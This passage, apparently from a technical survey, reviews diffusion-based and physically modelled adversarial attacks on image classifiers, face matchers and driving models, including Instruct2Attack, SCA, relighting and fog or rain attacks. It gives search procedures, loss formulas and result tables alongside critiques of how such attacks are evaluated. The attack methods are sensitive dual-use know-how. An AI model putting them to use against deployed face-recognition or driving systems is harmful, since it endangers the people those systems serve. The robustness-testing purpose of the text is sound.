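An attack can transfer well without meaningful edits, though Wang and Cullina suggest that their edits transfer because they capture meaningful features that different classifiers share. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses only Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, without denoising. It encodes a photograph into 4,096 numbers, adjusts these for 150 steps to raise a substitute classifier's loss, and decodes the result. At each step it tests the picture under random resizing and cropping,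 so that the attack doesn't depend on one exact size.

With a ResNet-50 as the substitute, these images fooled eight other classifiers 88.7% of the time on average, compared with 45.9% for DiffAttack. Encoding and decoding images without an attack gave an error rate of 10.2%. Shaar and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the decoder, which turns small changes in the code into smooth, broad patterns instead of fine noise. Such patterns survive resizing and seem to affect many types of network, but they don't correspond to attributes such as a smile or fog.

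They are also easy to see. In a small study, participants mistook far fewer of these images for originals than they did DiffAttack's. The attack is meant to limit each pixel's change to 16/255 of the range, but it enforces the limit only through a penalty. If every pixel had stayed within the limit, PSNR would be at least 24 decibels. The average was 22.3, so many images must have exceeded the limit. Turning off a smoothing step raised the average success rate, which includes attacks on the substitute itself, from 89.9% to 98.2% and lowered PSNR to 19.8 decibels.

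Results for the same attack vary between papers. DiffAttack images made against a ResNet-50 fooled a ViT 52.9% of the time in Wang and Cullina's test, but 29.4% in Shaar and colleagues' test. Wang and Cullina report a perceptual distance of 0.137 for ACA, while Jiang and colleagues report 0.37. A lead of a few points over figures copied from another paper is therefore weak evidence that an attack is better.

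None of these experiments measured how naming the attribute affects transfer. The closest evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who tested their ImageNet pictures on a separate network trained to resist pixel attacks. Among pictures made against a ResNet-50, 64.9% of SemDiff's fooled that network, compared with 58.7% of AdvDiff's. The SemDiff pictures used adversarial shifts, so the six-point difference could come from the named weather and blur attributes or from whatever the adversarial loss added to them. Repeating the test with ordinary shifts would separate these two explanations.

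## Using text prompts and editing instructions

SemDiff needs a newly trained shift for each attribute, and most other diffusion attacks don't target a specified attribute. With an editor that accepts text, an attacker can request any change they can describe, such as mud on a car's tyres, without training anything. But many different images fit the same request, so an attacker who can choose among them may fool a classifier with something other than the mud.

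### Captions and instructions

A caption-guided editor takes a description of the finished picture. To make a road wet, the user inverts the photograph under a caption such as "a car on a dry road" and regenerates it under "a car on a wet road". The second caption doesn't specify what to keep. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) point out in *InstructPix2Pix* that even "a picture of a cat" and "a picture of a black cat" may produce very different cats. The editor therefore needs another way to preserve the rest of the picture, such as the noise recovered by inversion. Prompt-to-Prompt instead copies the attention maps, which link words to image regions, from the first picture to the second.

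An instruction-guided editor takes the photograph and a command such as "make the road wet". The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) lists InstructPix2Pix as the first system that learned to do this. Pictures from before and after such edits are hard to collect in large numbers, so Brooks and colleagues generated them:

1. They wrote 700 examples by hand, each with a caption, an instruction and the caption that would fit after the edit.
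2. They trained the language model GPT-3 on these examples and had it write about 454,000 more.
3. For each pair of captions, they generated 100 pairs of images with Stable Diffusion and Prompt-to-Prompt, copying attention for a different share of the steps each time. They filtered the pairs with CLIP, to keep those whose images differed in the same way as the captions.
4. They trained a diffusion model to produce the second image from the first image and the instruction.

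InstructPix2Pix receives the source image as an extra input at every denoising step and starts from random noise, so it needs no inversion. An edit takes seconds, but the same instruction gives different edits with different starting noise, and no setting reproduces the source exactly. Brooks and colleagues left the instruction blank in some training examples, but the target was presumably still an edited picture, so the editor was not trained to return the source unchanged. A tester can run the editor with a blank instruction to see how many errors it causes by itself, but some of those outputs may contain unrequested edits.

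The generated training pairs also contain unintended changes, which the editor learns to repeat. When Brooks and colleagues asked it to make people look like flight attendants and then like doctors, the results reflected correlations between profession and gender. An instruction that never mentions gender could therefore change the correct answer for a gender classifier. Brooks and colleagues also show edits that changed too much of the picture or failed to isolate the object named in the instruction.

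### Image guidance against text guidance

Ordinary text guidance exaggerates the difference that a prompt makes to the noise estimate. InstructPix2Pix has two inputs, the source image I and the instruction T, and a separate scale for each:

ε̂ = ε(z, ∅, ∅) + s_I · [ε(z, I, ∅) − ε(z, ∅, ∅)] + s_T · [ε(z, I, T) − ε(z, I, ∅)]

Here z is the noisy latent code and ∅ marks a blank input. The first bracket is the effect of adding the source image, and the second is the effect of then adding the instruction. Raising s_I keeps the result closer to the source, and raising s_T makes the edit stronger.

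In an invented example, suppose that for one value in the latent code the image bracket is +0.20, towards a dry road, and the text bracket is −0.04, towards a wet one. With s_I at 1.5 and s_T at 7.5, the brackets contribute +0.30 and −0.30 and cancel. Raising s_T to 10 gives a total of −0.10, so the road gets wetter. Keeping s_T at 7.5 and raising s_I to 2 gives +0.10, so the road stays dry.

Brooks and colleagues adjusted the scales s_I and s_T for each picture, and usually got the best results with s_I between 1 and 1.5 and s_T between 5 and 10. At the same edit strength, their results stayed closer to the source than those of SDEdit, the method that AdvDiffEdit builds on. A tester can also adjust the scales for each picture by looking at the edits before running the attacked model. If the tester runs the model first and then adjusts the scales until it errs, the adjustment is a search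 and counts as part of the attack.

### Attacking through the guidance

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Instruct2Attack*, turned the two kinds of guidance into controls. They keep the editor's weights, the photograph, the instruction and the starting noise fixed, and multiply each bracket by a grid of weights:

ε̂ = ε(z, ∅, ∅) + s_I · α ⊙ [ε(z, I, ∅) − ε(z, ∅, ∅)] + s_T · β ⊙ [ε(z, I, T) − ε(z, I, ∅)]

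The latent code of a 256 × 256 picture has 4,096 values, so α and β together contain 8,192 numbers, slightly fewer than a code in StyleGAN's W+ space. Each weight ranges from 0, which removes the guidance, to 1, which leaves it at full strength. The attack can therefore only weaken the guidance, but it can do so in some places and not others. Where α is close to 0, the editor is guided much less strongly towards the source.

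The search starts with every weight at 1, which gives the plain edit. It then takes up to 200 gradient steps to maximise

L_CE(f(x*), y) − 100 · max(0, d(x*, x) − 0.3),

where L_CE is large when the classifier f gives the correct label y a low probability, and d is the LPIPS perceptual distance between the edited image x* and the source x. The penalty applies only above a distance of 0.3. The search stops as soon as the classifier errs within that limit. If the final image is still too far from the source, a last procedure turns text guidance off, raises image guidance until the image is close enough, and then restores as much text guidance as the limit allows. In one test, the search itself met the limit for every image.

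InstructPix2Pix's plain edits had an average distance of 0.29 from the source, so the limit of 0.3 allows an ordinary edit. But the limit covers all changes to the image, not just those to the requested attribute, so adding snow behind a bird and reshaping the bird's beak both count towards it.

Liu and colleagues wrote four instructions to use on every photograph: "make it at night", "make it in snow", "make it a sketch painting" and "make it a vintage photo". GPT-4 wrote a fifth for each photograph, based on the correct label and a caption from another model, BLIP-2. The researchers gave GPT-4 50 handwritten examples and told it not to change the category of any object. For a panda, it suggested adding bamboo to the background. For a baby's crib, it suggested "Add a teddy bear", which doesn't change the crib but adds an object with its own ImageNet class, so a classifier that then outputs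 "teddy bear" would be correctly naming something in the picture.

### Results on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues tested six networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs: ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two sizes of ConvNeXt (a more recent convolutional network) and two of Swin (a transformer). They tested each network undefended, after training on pixel attacks, and with DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model before the network classifies the image. The table gives accuracy for two of the networks. The Instruct2Attack figures are averages over the five instructions.

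| Classifier | Unedited | PGD | StAdv | LPA | Instruct2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained on pixel attacks | 64.0% | 39.0% | 36.6% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50, DiffPure | 70.5% | 69.2% | 56.2% | 68.6% | 46.9% |
| Swin-L, undefended | 85.1% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Swin-L, trained on pixel attacks | 78.9% | 59.4% | 51.6% | 1.4% | 5.0% |
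| Swin-L, DiffPure | 81.4% | 80.7% | 74.5% | 79.9% | 55.2% |

PGD could change each pixel by at most 4/255 of the range. StAdv bends small areas of the image. Like PGD, LPA adds noise, but under the same limit on perceptual distance as Instruct2Attack. The other baselines, which included simulated fog and snow, did not lower average accuracy as much as StAdv.

Liu and colleagues highlight the Swin-L trained on pixel attacks, which was then the strongest model on a public ImageNet leaderboard. Its accuracy was 59.6% under AutoAttack, a standard set of pixel attacks, and 5.0% under Instruct2Attack. But AutoAttack had to stay within 4/255, a much tighter limit than Instruct2Attack's. LPA, which adds noise, was a stronger attack than Instruct2Attack at the same perceptual distance, and reduced the Swin-L's accuracy to 1.4%. Across the 16 classifiers without DiffPure, average accuracy was 0.4%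 under LPA and 4.4% under Instruct2Attack.

Instruct2Attack did better than LPA against DiffPure, which removes fine noise but leaves visible changes in place. In a smaller test on 200 photographs, where both attacks took DiffPure into account while searching, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 9.0% under Instruct2Attack and 46.0% under LPA. This is good evidence that Instruct2Attack makes broad, visible changes, but it doesn't show that they are the requested ones, since an unrequested change such as a redrawn beak would survive DiffPure as well as requested snow does.

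The images also transferred better between classifiers trained on pixel attacks, reducing their average accuracy to 39.9%, compared with 54.8% for LPA and 60.8% for StAdv. StAdv transferred slightly better between undefended classifiers. Liu and colleagues report a transfer success rate of 82.6% from Swin-L to ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 was apparently the version trained on pixel attacks, which misclassifies 47% of unedited photographs. If so, the attack is responsible only for errors on photographs that the ResNet-18 had classified correctly before editing, and it caused errors on at least two thirds of those.

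Instruct2Attack also worked on Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 kinds of scene. It reduced the accuracy of three undefended classifiers from about 53% to below 1%. With the DiffPure defense, accuracy under attack was between 27% and 31%. The editing instructions are more likely to change the correct label here because Places365 has a class for snowfields, so "Make it in snow" can turn a photograph of a field into one of a snowfield.

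### What the instruction does by itself

A text-guided attack can succeed because the requested change confuses the classifier, because the attacker tried many instructions and kept the worst, or because a search changed how the editor carried out one instruction. Liu and colleagues' test of "make it in snow" on 500 photographs separates the instruction from the search:

| Accuracy | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L |
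|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited photographs | 77.4% | 84.0% | 82.4% |
| Plain snow edit | 71.6% | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| Search over text guidance (β) | 30.4% | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| Search over image guidance (α) | 25.4% | 35.4% | 36.0% |
| Search over both | 2.0% | 13.4% | 8.8% |

The snow instruction alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 6 points and did not lower Swin-L's. The search then lowered their accuracy by 70 and 74 points, respectively. Liu and colleagues believe that the failures reflect gaps in the training data, where snowy and night-time scenes are less common. The edits made without the search give little support to this explanation, at least for snow, because the classifiers labeled nearly all of them correctly.

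The search over text guidance supports the same conclusion. Because β can only weaken the instruction, that attack fooled the classifiers with less than the full snow guidance. Its advantage came from choosing where to apply the guidance. Qiu and colleagues' attack on StarGAN worked similarly, by selecting features from an edit that was harmless as a whole.

Tightening the limit on perceptual distance from 0.3 to 0.1 raised ResNet-18's accuracy under the attack from 2.0% to 15.6%. The average plain edit changes the picture by nearly three times the tighter limit, so images made under that limit probably show little snow, yet most of them still fooled the classifier.

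The choice of instruction also made little difference. Average accuracy over all the classifiers ranged only from 15.4% for "make it a vintage photo" to 17.6% for "make it in snow", and Liu and colleagues conclude that the attack isn't sensitive to the prompt. This is convenient for an attacker, but it makes the success rate almost useless for judging how well a classifier handles vintage photographs or snow. The figures for plain edits are better for that purpose.

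Those figures depend on whether the editor made the requested changes. In an invented example, snow is visible in only 60 of 100 edited photographs, and accuracy falls by 3 points overall. If the other 40 pictures caused no additional errors, accuracy on the snowy ones fell by 5 points. Swin-L's unchanged accuracy could mean that it recognises objects in snow, or that the editor often added very little. People should therefore check a sample of the plain edits before anyone reports the result.

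### Keeping the worst of many prompts

An attacker who can't search inside the editor can still try one instruction after another. If each prompt fools the model with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k prompts works is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 0.1 and there are ten harmless prompts, for example, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The attack success rate would then be about 65%, even though the classifier is right on 90% of the edited images.

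Real attempts are rarely independent, as Qiu and colleagues' results for 17 attributes showed. If one photograph in ten fooled the model under all ten prompts and the others never did, each prompt would have a success rate of 10%, and so would the ten combined. A test report should therefore give both the average success rate for a single prompt and the share of photographs on which at least one prompt succeeded. Liu and colleagues report only the average over their five instructions.

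Trying many prompts also produces more label changes, which are edits that change the correct answer. Suppose each of ten prompts independently has a 0.1 chance of changing the model's answer, with 0.08 from real errors and 0.02 from label changes. An attacker who keeps the first image that gets a new answer succeeds on 65% of photographs, but a fifth of those successes are label changes, so the valid success rate is 52%. If people check every image that gets a new answer and the attacker keeps a valid one when there is one, the valid success rate rises to 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

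Changing the starting noise gives an attacker more attempts, just as adding prompts does. Ten prompts with five noise samples each make 50 attempts, and at p = 0.1 the chance of at least one success would be 99.5%. Liu and colleagues fixed the random seed, so their results don't include the gain from resampling the noise. A tester should record how many samples each prompt received.

An attacker can also search for prompts systematically. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) combines words into prompts for a text-to-image model, favouring prompts whose images fool the classifier but still contain enough of the intended class. The method generates new images, but the same kind of search could choose editing instructions. Because the resulting phrase is readable, a tester can find the worst phrase on one set of photographs and measure its success rate on another. If the rate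 stays high, the classifier has a weakness that the phrase describes, but if it falls to that of an ordinary prompt, the phrase only worked by chance on the first set.

### Using a description to hold the content fixed

Text can also tell an editor what to preserve. In SCA, the attack by Pan and colleagues, a model that reads images, LLaVA-NeXT, writes a detailed caption of the source image. The attack then works as follows:

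1. Run DDPM inversion with the caption as the prompt, which gives a starting latent and a noise map for every step.
2. Keep the caption and the noise maps fixed, and change each value of the starting latent by at most 0.1, over ten rounds, to raise a classifier's loss.
3. Regenerate the picture under the same caption.

Pan and colleagues rely on the caption and the noise maps to preserve the content, with no term in the loss for similarity to the source image. They report that penalising pixel differences helps very little. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to compare SCA with ACA, the earlier attack that optimises the starting noise. The success rates are for images made to attack a ResNet-50.

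| Measurement | ACA | SCA |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual distance from the source (lower is closer) | 0.597 | 0.136 |
| CLIP similarity to the source (higher is closer) | 0.744 | 0.890 |
| Seconds per image | 125.3 | 9.9 |
| Average success as published | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Average success on the nine other classifiers | 59.5% | 59.3% |

The last two rows differ because the published average for SCA includes the ResNet-50 that Pan and colleagues used to make the images, while the average for ACA leaves it out. They also made images against three other classifiers, and SCA leads by 3 to 4 points in the published averages each time. When both attacks are averaged over the same nine targets, the difference is never more than 0.6 points. SCA therefore transfers about as well as ACA, and its advantages are speed and similarity to the source.

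The size of the similarity advantage is uncertain, because other papers report much smaller perceptual distances for ACA, and Wang and Cullina's figure for ACA is almost the same as SCA's. The two methods also differ in inversion method, gradient estimation and caption, so the comparison doesn't show how much the caption contributes.

A caption can preserve only what it mentions. "A small brown bird on a branch" fits many species, and ImageNet has separate classes for dozens of birds, so an edit could change the species and still match the caption. The caption also doesn't specify which attribute to change. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, the attack altered the lettering on a coffee cup and the pattern in the coffee, though nobody had specified either change. SCA is therefore better suited to finding natural-looking errors than to testing a classifier on a chosen attribute.

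*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) uses captions in the same way. It prompts a model with "Describe this image", uses the output as the text prompt, and changes the latent only when little noise remains. Lu and colleagues' privacy method also starts from an automatic caption, but uses it to find what to disturb. Its loss rewards edits that shift the attention between the caption's words and the image away from the original pattern.

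### Generating from a prompt and a target label

*VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) generates a picture from a text prompt, guiding the denoising so that the picture matches the prompt but the classifier outputs a wrong label chosen in advance. It reports nearly 100% success with white-box access. As with Song and colleagues' generated images, the only evidence of a picture's correct label is what the model was asked to generate, so many of the reported successes could be pictures that the classifier labelled correctly.

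*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) addresses the vagueness of such prompts. "A dog in a park" fits many pictures, so a gradient computed partway through denoising may not suit the final one. The method roughly predicts the remaining steps to keep the search moving in a steady direction. It also uses a taxonomy of labels to set the boundary between right and wrong answers. Presumably, a classifier that confuses two breeds doesn't count as fooled if the prompt asked only for a dog.

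### Newer editors and models that answer in words

Instruct2Attack's results come from an editor released in 2022. Later editors try to confine each edit more closely. FoI, a system covered in *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing*, finds the region an instruction refers to and adjusts the editor's attention to keep the edit there. Such an editor would make it harder for an attacker to hide other changes, but it could also make the requested change stronger. A tester who switches editors has to repeat the plain edits as well as the attack, because the old baseline no longer applies.

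Instruct2Attack needs gradients from both the editor and the attacked model. If a company offers its editor only as a service that takes an instruction and returns a picture, an attacker can vary the instruction, the source image and perhaps the random seed, but not α, β or the latent code. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) draw the same distinction between attacks that use a diffusion model's gradients and those that use it only to render images.

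Their survey, which focuses on language models, lists 18 papers on diffusion attacks against image classifiers and ten on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They describe the second group as jailbreaks, which try to get a model to produce text that it should refuse to produce. An attribute edit instead aims to make the model misreport what the picture shows.

A tester who edits images with text instructions has to keep both the question and its correct answer the same. After the instruction "make the road wet", a model that describes a wet road is right, even though it would have described the original image differently. Asking "How many people are crossing the road?" is a clearer test, as long as people still count the same number in the edited image.

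## Changing the lighting or the weather

An instruction such as "make it foggy" doesn't specify how far away objects are, so the editing model has to estimate their distances. Fog hides a distant car more than a near one, and low sun brightens only the surfaces that face it, so these edits depend on the shape of the scene and not only its appearance. A picture with fog in the wrong places can still look convincing, but if a detector misses a pedestrian in it, the error is weak evidence of how the detector would perform in real fog.

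### What the edit has to follow

The simplest model of lighting multiplies two quantities at each pixel:

I = R · S

R is the reflectance, the share of light that the surface sends back. S is the shading, the amount of light that reaches the surface, which depends on the angle between the surface and the light. To relight a photograph, the editor keeps R and replaces S with a new shading S′:

I′ = R · S′ = I · S′/S

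If a patch of cheek has a reflectance of 0.6 and a shading of 0.5, its pixel value is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. If the lamp moves and the shading falls to 0.2, the new value is 0.30 × 0.2/0.5, or 0.12. This calculation uses only the old pixel value and the two shadings, so the editor doesn't need the reflectance. It computes the shadings from the direction the surface faces.

Cast shadows make this calculation wrong because they depend on what stands between the surface and the lamp. If the nose shadows the same patch of cheek, its pixel value might be 0.06. An editor that uses only surface direction still calculates a shading of 0.5, which gives the patch a reflectance of 0.12, as if the skin were dark. When the lamp moves to the other side and the shading rises to 0.8, the editor produces a value of about 0.10, but the real cheek would have a value of 0.48. The edited face keeps the old shadow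 and lacks any shadows the new lamp would cast.

For fog, the standard formula is

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

J is the pixel value in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and d is the distance to the object. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and β sets how quickly the fog removes it. Take a pedestrian in a dark coat (J = 0.2) in front of a wall (J = 0.5), with A = 0.8 and β = 0.05 per metre:

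| Distance | t | Coat | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 10 m | 0.607 | 0.436 | 0.618 | 0.182 |
| 50 m | 0.082 | 0.751 | 0.775 | 0.025 |

The pedestrian is plainly visible at 10 metres, but at 50 metres in the same fog, the pedestrian's coat differs from the wall by about six of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

An ordinary photograph doesn't record distance, so another network usually has to estimate it. If that network wrongly places the nearer pedestrian at 50 metres, the editor adds enough fog to nearly hide someone who would still be visible in real fog. If the detector then misses that pedestrian, the miss is counted as the detector's error even though the depth estimate caused it.

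Rain is even harder to simulate because it adds streaks to the air and drops to the lens, and it makes the road darker and more reflective, so that a car's tail lights appear again in the tarmac below them. *AutoWeather4D* (2026), which presents an editor for driving videos that works from maps of the scene's geometry, lists splashes from vehicles among the effects the editor can't yet capture well.

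### Searching the light on a 3D object

*Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) avoids the guesswork by starting from 3D models of objects. Its renderer computes an image from an object's shape, texture and lighting, and also computes how each pixel changes with each lighting parameter. A gradient search can therefore work back through the renderer to adjust the lighting, just as it does through an attribute editor to adjust the editor's controls.

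The attack represents the light with 49 numbers for each of three colours. The numbers are weights on spherical harmonics, a standard set of patterns on a sphere that range from uniform light to fine variation. By the paper's formula, 18 of the 49 have no effect because their patterns cancel out on a matte surface, so the search had only 93 useful numbers to adjust across the three colours. It usually needed fewer than ten steps, which took a few seconds.

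The attacked model was a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. New lighting changed its top prediction for a T-shirt from "T-shirt" (86% confidence) to "miniskirt" (28%), with "T-shirt" second at 21%. It also classified a relit street sign as a water tower. When each lighting parameter could change by at most 0.1, lighting found by a search fooled the classifier more often than random lighting did.

Of 5,000 images made to fool ResNet, 81.2% also fooled AlexNet, 78.6% SqueezeNet, 65.0% VGG and 43.5% DenseNet. AlexNet and SqueezeNet are weak classifiers and may have misclassified some of these objects under the original lighting too.

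The lights also fooled the classifier from some new camera angles. A light chosen to fool it from one view did so from 29.4% of the other views, and a light chosen for five views did so from 64.2%. When Liu and colleagues changed the object's shape instead, the rates were 0.6% and 3.6%.

With so many numbers to adjust, the search can produce coloured light from several directions at once, which resembles stage lighting more than the light on a street. A stricter version allowed only daylight, described by the cloudiness of the air and two angles for the sun. This version found errors less often, but it is more informative for testing outdoor cameras. In both versions, the renderer treats every surface as matte and leaves out cast shadows.

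### Relighting a face

In *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) applied the ratio S′/S to photographs of faces. They estimated the direction each part of the face points and described the light with nine spherical harmonics weights, L. The attack searches for new weights L′ that minimize the similarity a face matcher computes between the relit face and the source, without changing any weight by more than ε. It takes ten gradient steps of size ε/10.

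The test used CelebA and VGGFace2, another collection of face photographs, with 16 pictures of each person. The attack relit eight of them, and the matcher, FaceNet, compared the results with the other eight. The attack had white-box access to FaceNet. Zhang and colleagues report AUC, the chance that a pair of photographs of the same person scores higher than a pair showing different people. The table shows 100% minus AUC, which is the chance that the matcher ranks the two pairs the wrong way round.

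| Limit on each weight (ε) | CelebA, random light | CelebA, searched light | VGGFace2, random light | VGGFace2, searched light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.7% | 10.5% | 3.7% | 16.6% |
| 0.8 | 4.9% | 27.6% | 8.8% | 32.1% |

Testing with random lights shows how well the matcher works under varied lighting, and on CelebA its performance hardly dropped up to ε = 0.4. Searching for the most damaging lights shows how much worse it can get within the same limit. These results are not attack success rates, because a deployed matcher compares each score with a fixed threshold.

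The gap between the two arises partly because the search can make larger changes. A random weight changes by ε/2 on average, while the search can push all nine weights to the full ε. A fairer comparison is between searched lights at 0.4 and random lights at 0.8. On CelebA, these give 10.5% and 4.9% respectively, so the search does about twice as much damage, not the 15 times that the row for 0.4 suggests.

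Lighting changes optimized against FaceNet degraded two other face matchers just as much. At ε = 0.4 on CelebA, AUC fell by 0.10 for FaceNet, 0.11 for ArcFace and 0.11 for CosFace. Pixel attacks rarely transfer this well. The lighting attack probably does because the new light hides parts of the face that every matcher uses. If so, people may need those parts too. At larger values of ε, FaceNet was most sensitive to light from below, and people rarely see faces lit from that angle. The automatic scores for naturalness also got worse as ε rose.

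### Translating a street into another season

Weather attacks on driving models began with ordinary image-to-image translation. *DeepRoad* (2018) trained a GAN to add snow or rain to driving footage, then compared the steering angles that a model predicted for the original and altered versions. Since the road was unchanged, the angle should have stayed about the same, and a difference beyond a chosen bound counted as an inconsistency. The test found thousands of inconsistencies, though the count depends on how strict the bound is. The GAN was trained without using the steering models, so the test measures ordinary robustness.

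*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) also trained the translator to produce fog that misleads the steering model. This fog changed the predicted angle by nearly one radian on average, or almost 60 degrees. That is a worst-case result for one translator, and it is hard to relate to real fog because a learned translator has no β that a tester could set to match a known visibility. A translator trained on the steering model's errors may also hide a harmful pattern in the fog, as SemDiff's adversarial shifts probably did in a smile.

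Joshi and colleagues also tried their attribute search on traffic scenes. They trained AttGAN on the time-of-day labels of Berkeley Deep Drive, a large set of driving videos, and searched for attribute settings that would fool a classifier of road objects. The appendix shows pictures in which the classifier mistook cars for trucks or traffic signs, and trucks and signs for cars. It gives no success rate, so the pictures show only that such errors occur. Time of day is also entangled with other features of a scene. At night the sky darkens, but headlights, street lamps and their reflections also appear, and any of these changes could have caused the errors.

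### Placing the rain, haze and snow

An attacker who keeps a physical model of the weather can search over its parameters. Uniform fog has only two, the density β and the brightness A, which is too few for much of an attack. *AdvHaze* (2021) therefore lets β vary from place to place in the picture:

t(x) = exp(−β(x) · d(x))

Real fog is patchy, so some variation in β is reasonable. But if β could take a separate value at every pixel, the attacker could set each pixel anywhere between its clear value and the fog's brightness, which would amount to a pixel attack that can only move values towards grey. A test of fog needs β to change slowly across the scene, and the report should include how slowly it changes.

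An attacker who adds rain to an image can choose where the streaks fall. *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (2020) tested whether its attack succeeded simply because it added a lot of rain. It compared rain patterns found by the attack's search with ordinary rain whose streaks covered the same area of the image, at two levels of heaviness. The searched patterns fooled image classifiers more often in every case. This is a good control because it fixes the severity and changes only the arrangement. Real rain isn't arranged to fool a classifier, though, so a camera in a storm would seldom record the worst pattern.

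Weather attacks have also been tested on optical flow, the task of estimating how each point in a video moves from one frame to the next. *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (2022) scattered 3,000 snowflakes at random through a 3D scene, then adjusted them to disrupt the estimate. Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023), in *Distracting Downpour*, extended the idea to rain and fog, with particles that move consistently between frames. Methods that had resisted small pixel changes proved especially vulnerable, so a model's performance against pixel attacks does not indicate how well it handles weather.

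A tester has to decide which motion counts as correct where a snowflake covers part of a car. The visible motion at that point is the snowflake's, so a model that outputs it is correct about the image, even if the user wanted the car's motion. If the tester counted such points as errors, any heavy snowfall would look like a successful attack.

### Diffusion editors for weather

Editors released in 2025 and 2026 give testers more control over the scene. *WeatherEdit* (2025) uses a diffusion model to change a scene's general look, then adds fog, rain or snow as moving particles in 3D, with adjustable severity. *IntrinsicWeather* (2025) separates a driving scene into maps of its underlying properties, then renders it under different weather. *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds tyre splashes and sweeping windscreen wipers to driving videos and is designed to keep the vehicles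 and road layout unchanged. None of these editors is an attack, but an attacker could search over their settings, and a tester could use *WeatherEdit* to run the same scene at several densities of fog.

Two attacks from 2026 use diffusion editors. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search over written editing instructions using only the classifier's scores. In each round, a language model that can read images suggests one change of background, one of weather and one of material or colour. An editor makes the changes, the classifier scores the resulting pictures, and the attack combines the suggestions that lower the correct label's score relative to other labels. It can use up to 100 queries per photograph.

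On 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, this attack fooled all eight tested classifiers more often than four earlier query-based attacks. The best of those four had already fooled a ResNet-50 82.6% of the time. The attack's overall success rates combine all three kinds of edit, so a tester can't use them to work out how much weather contributes. The same language model proposes the edits and checks whether the main object is still intact, so it may miss the same problems both times. A more useful finding for diagnosis is that instructions that worked on one photograph often worked on others of the same class, so their success was not just an accident of one edit.

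Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, attack a driving model called MapTR. It draws a map of the lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings around a car from the car's cameras, and the planning software steers by that map. The attack, MIRAGE, looks for shadows or wet patches that corrupt the map. It uses three devices to stay faithful to the scene:

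1. It inverts the real camera images, so that the search starts from the actual place.
2. It gives the generator the true road layout as an extra input, to discourage it from adding or removing a lane.
3. It uses CLIP to steer the change towards a named condition, such as a wet road.

With white-box access to MapTR, MIRAGE suppressed 57.7% of road-boundary detections on nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, while an ordinary pixel attack (PGD) suppressed 72%. But MIRAGE could also make MapTR draw boundaries that don't exist, 1.88 more per scene, which PGD and a printed-patch attack failed to do. These false boundaries made a planner stop unnecessarily in 33% of cases. Filters that remove fine noise restored 54% to 81% of the boundaries that PGD had suppressed, but only 19% to 36% of those that MIRAGE had suppressed, so most of MIRAGE's effect comes from broad, visible changes.

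Two vision-language models judged MIRAGE's pictures realistic 80% to 84% of the time, compared with 96% to 99% for clean photographs. But a dark shadow along the kerb can look natural and still hide the kerb, in which case omitting it from the map is correct. Feeding the true layout to the generator makes a hidden kerb less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### When the weather removes the evidence

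If fog hides a pedestrian completely, a detector that misses the person is correct, because the picture contains nothing for it to find. A car that keeps its speed is still dangerous, but the fault is its failure to slow down in poor visibility. A tester who copies the labels from the clear photograph to the foggy one will count every hidden pedestrian as a miss, so the attack success rate will rise with the density of the fog, however good the detector is.

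The limit therefore has to apply to each object separately. In the example above, the same fog leaves one pedestrian visible at 10 metres and almost hides another at 50. Removing the whole image from the test would discard the nearer pedestrian, who is a valid test case, while keeping both labels would penalise the model for missing a pedestrian it could not be expected to detect.

The attacks limit how far the lighting coefficients can change, but a change of 0.4 in a spherical harmonics weight doesn't correspond to a real lamp or to the point at which people stop recognising a face. *AutoWeather4D* describes a related conflict in weather editing, between producing heavy fog and keeping the distant background intact. Heavy fog hides distant objects, so an editor that keeps them visible can't show heavy fog realistically.

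A tester can set a limit by rendering each scene at increasing fog densities and asking viewers who haven't seen the clear version to mark every pedestrian. The limit for each pedestrian's label is the highest density at which, say, seven in ten viewers still find that pedestrian. The attack may use denser fog, but a detector's failure to find that pedestrian then no longer counts as a missed detection.

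Weather records also limit β. Meteorologists commonly define visibility V as the distance at which 5% of the light remains, so the fog equation gives V ≈ 3/β. If visibility on a road rarely falls below 150 metres, β should not exceed 0.02. If viewers need a difference of 0.02 to pick out a coat from a wall (an invented threshold), and the difference in clear air is 0.3, then t must be at least 0.067. At β = 0.02, this holds up to about 135 metres. The detector has to find pedestrians nearer than that, and the tester removes the labels of those farther away.

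Other conditions need their own measurements:

| Condition | What to measure | Edits to exclude |
|---|---|---|
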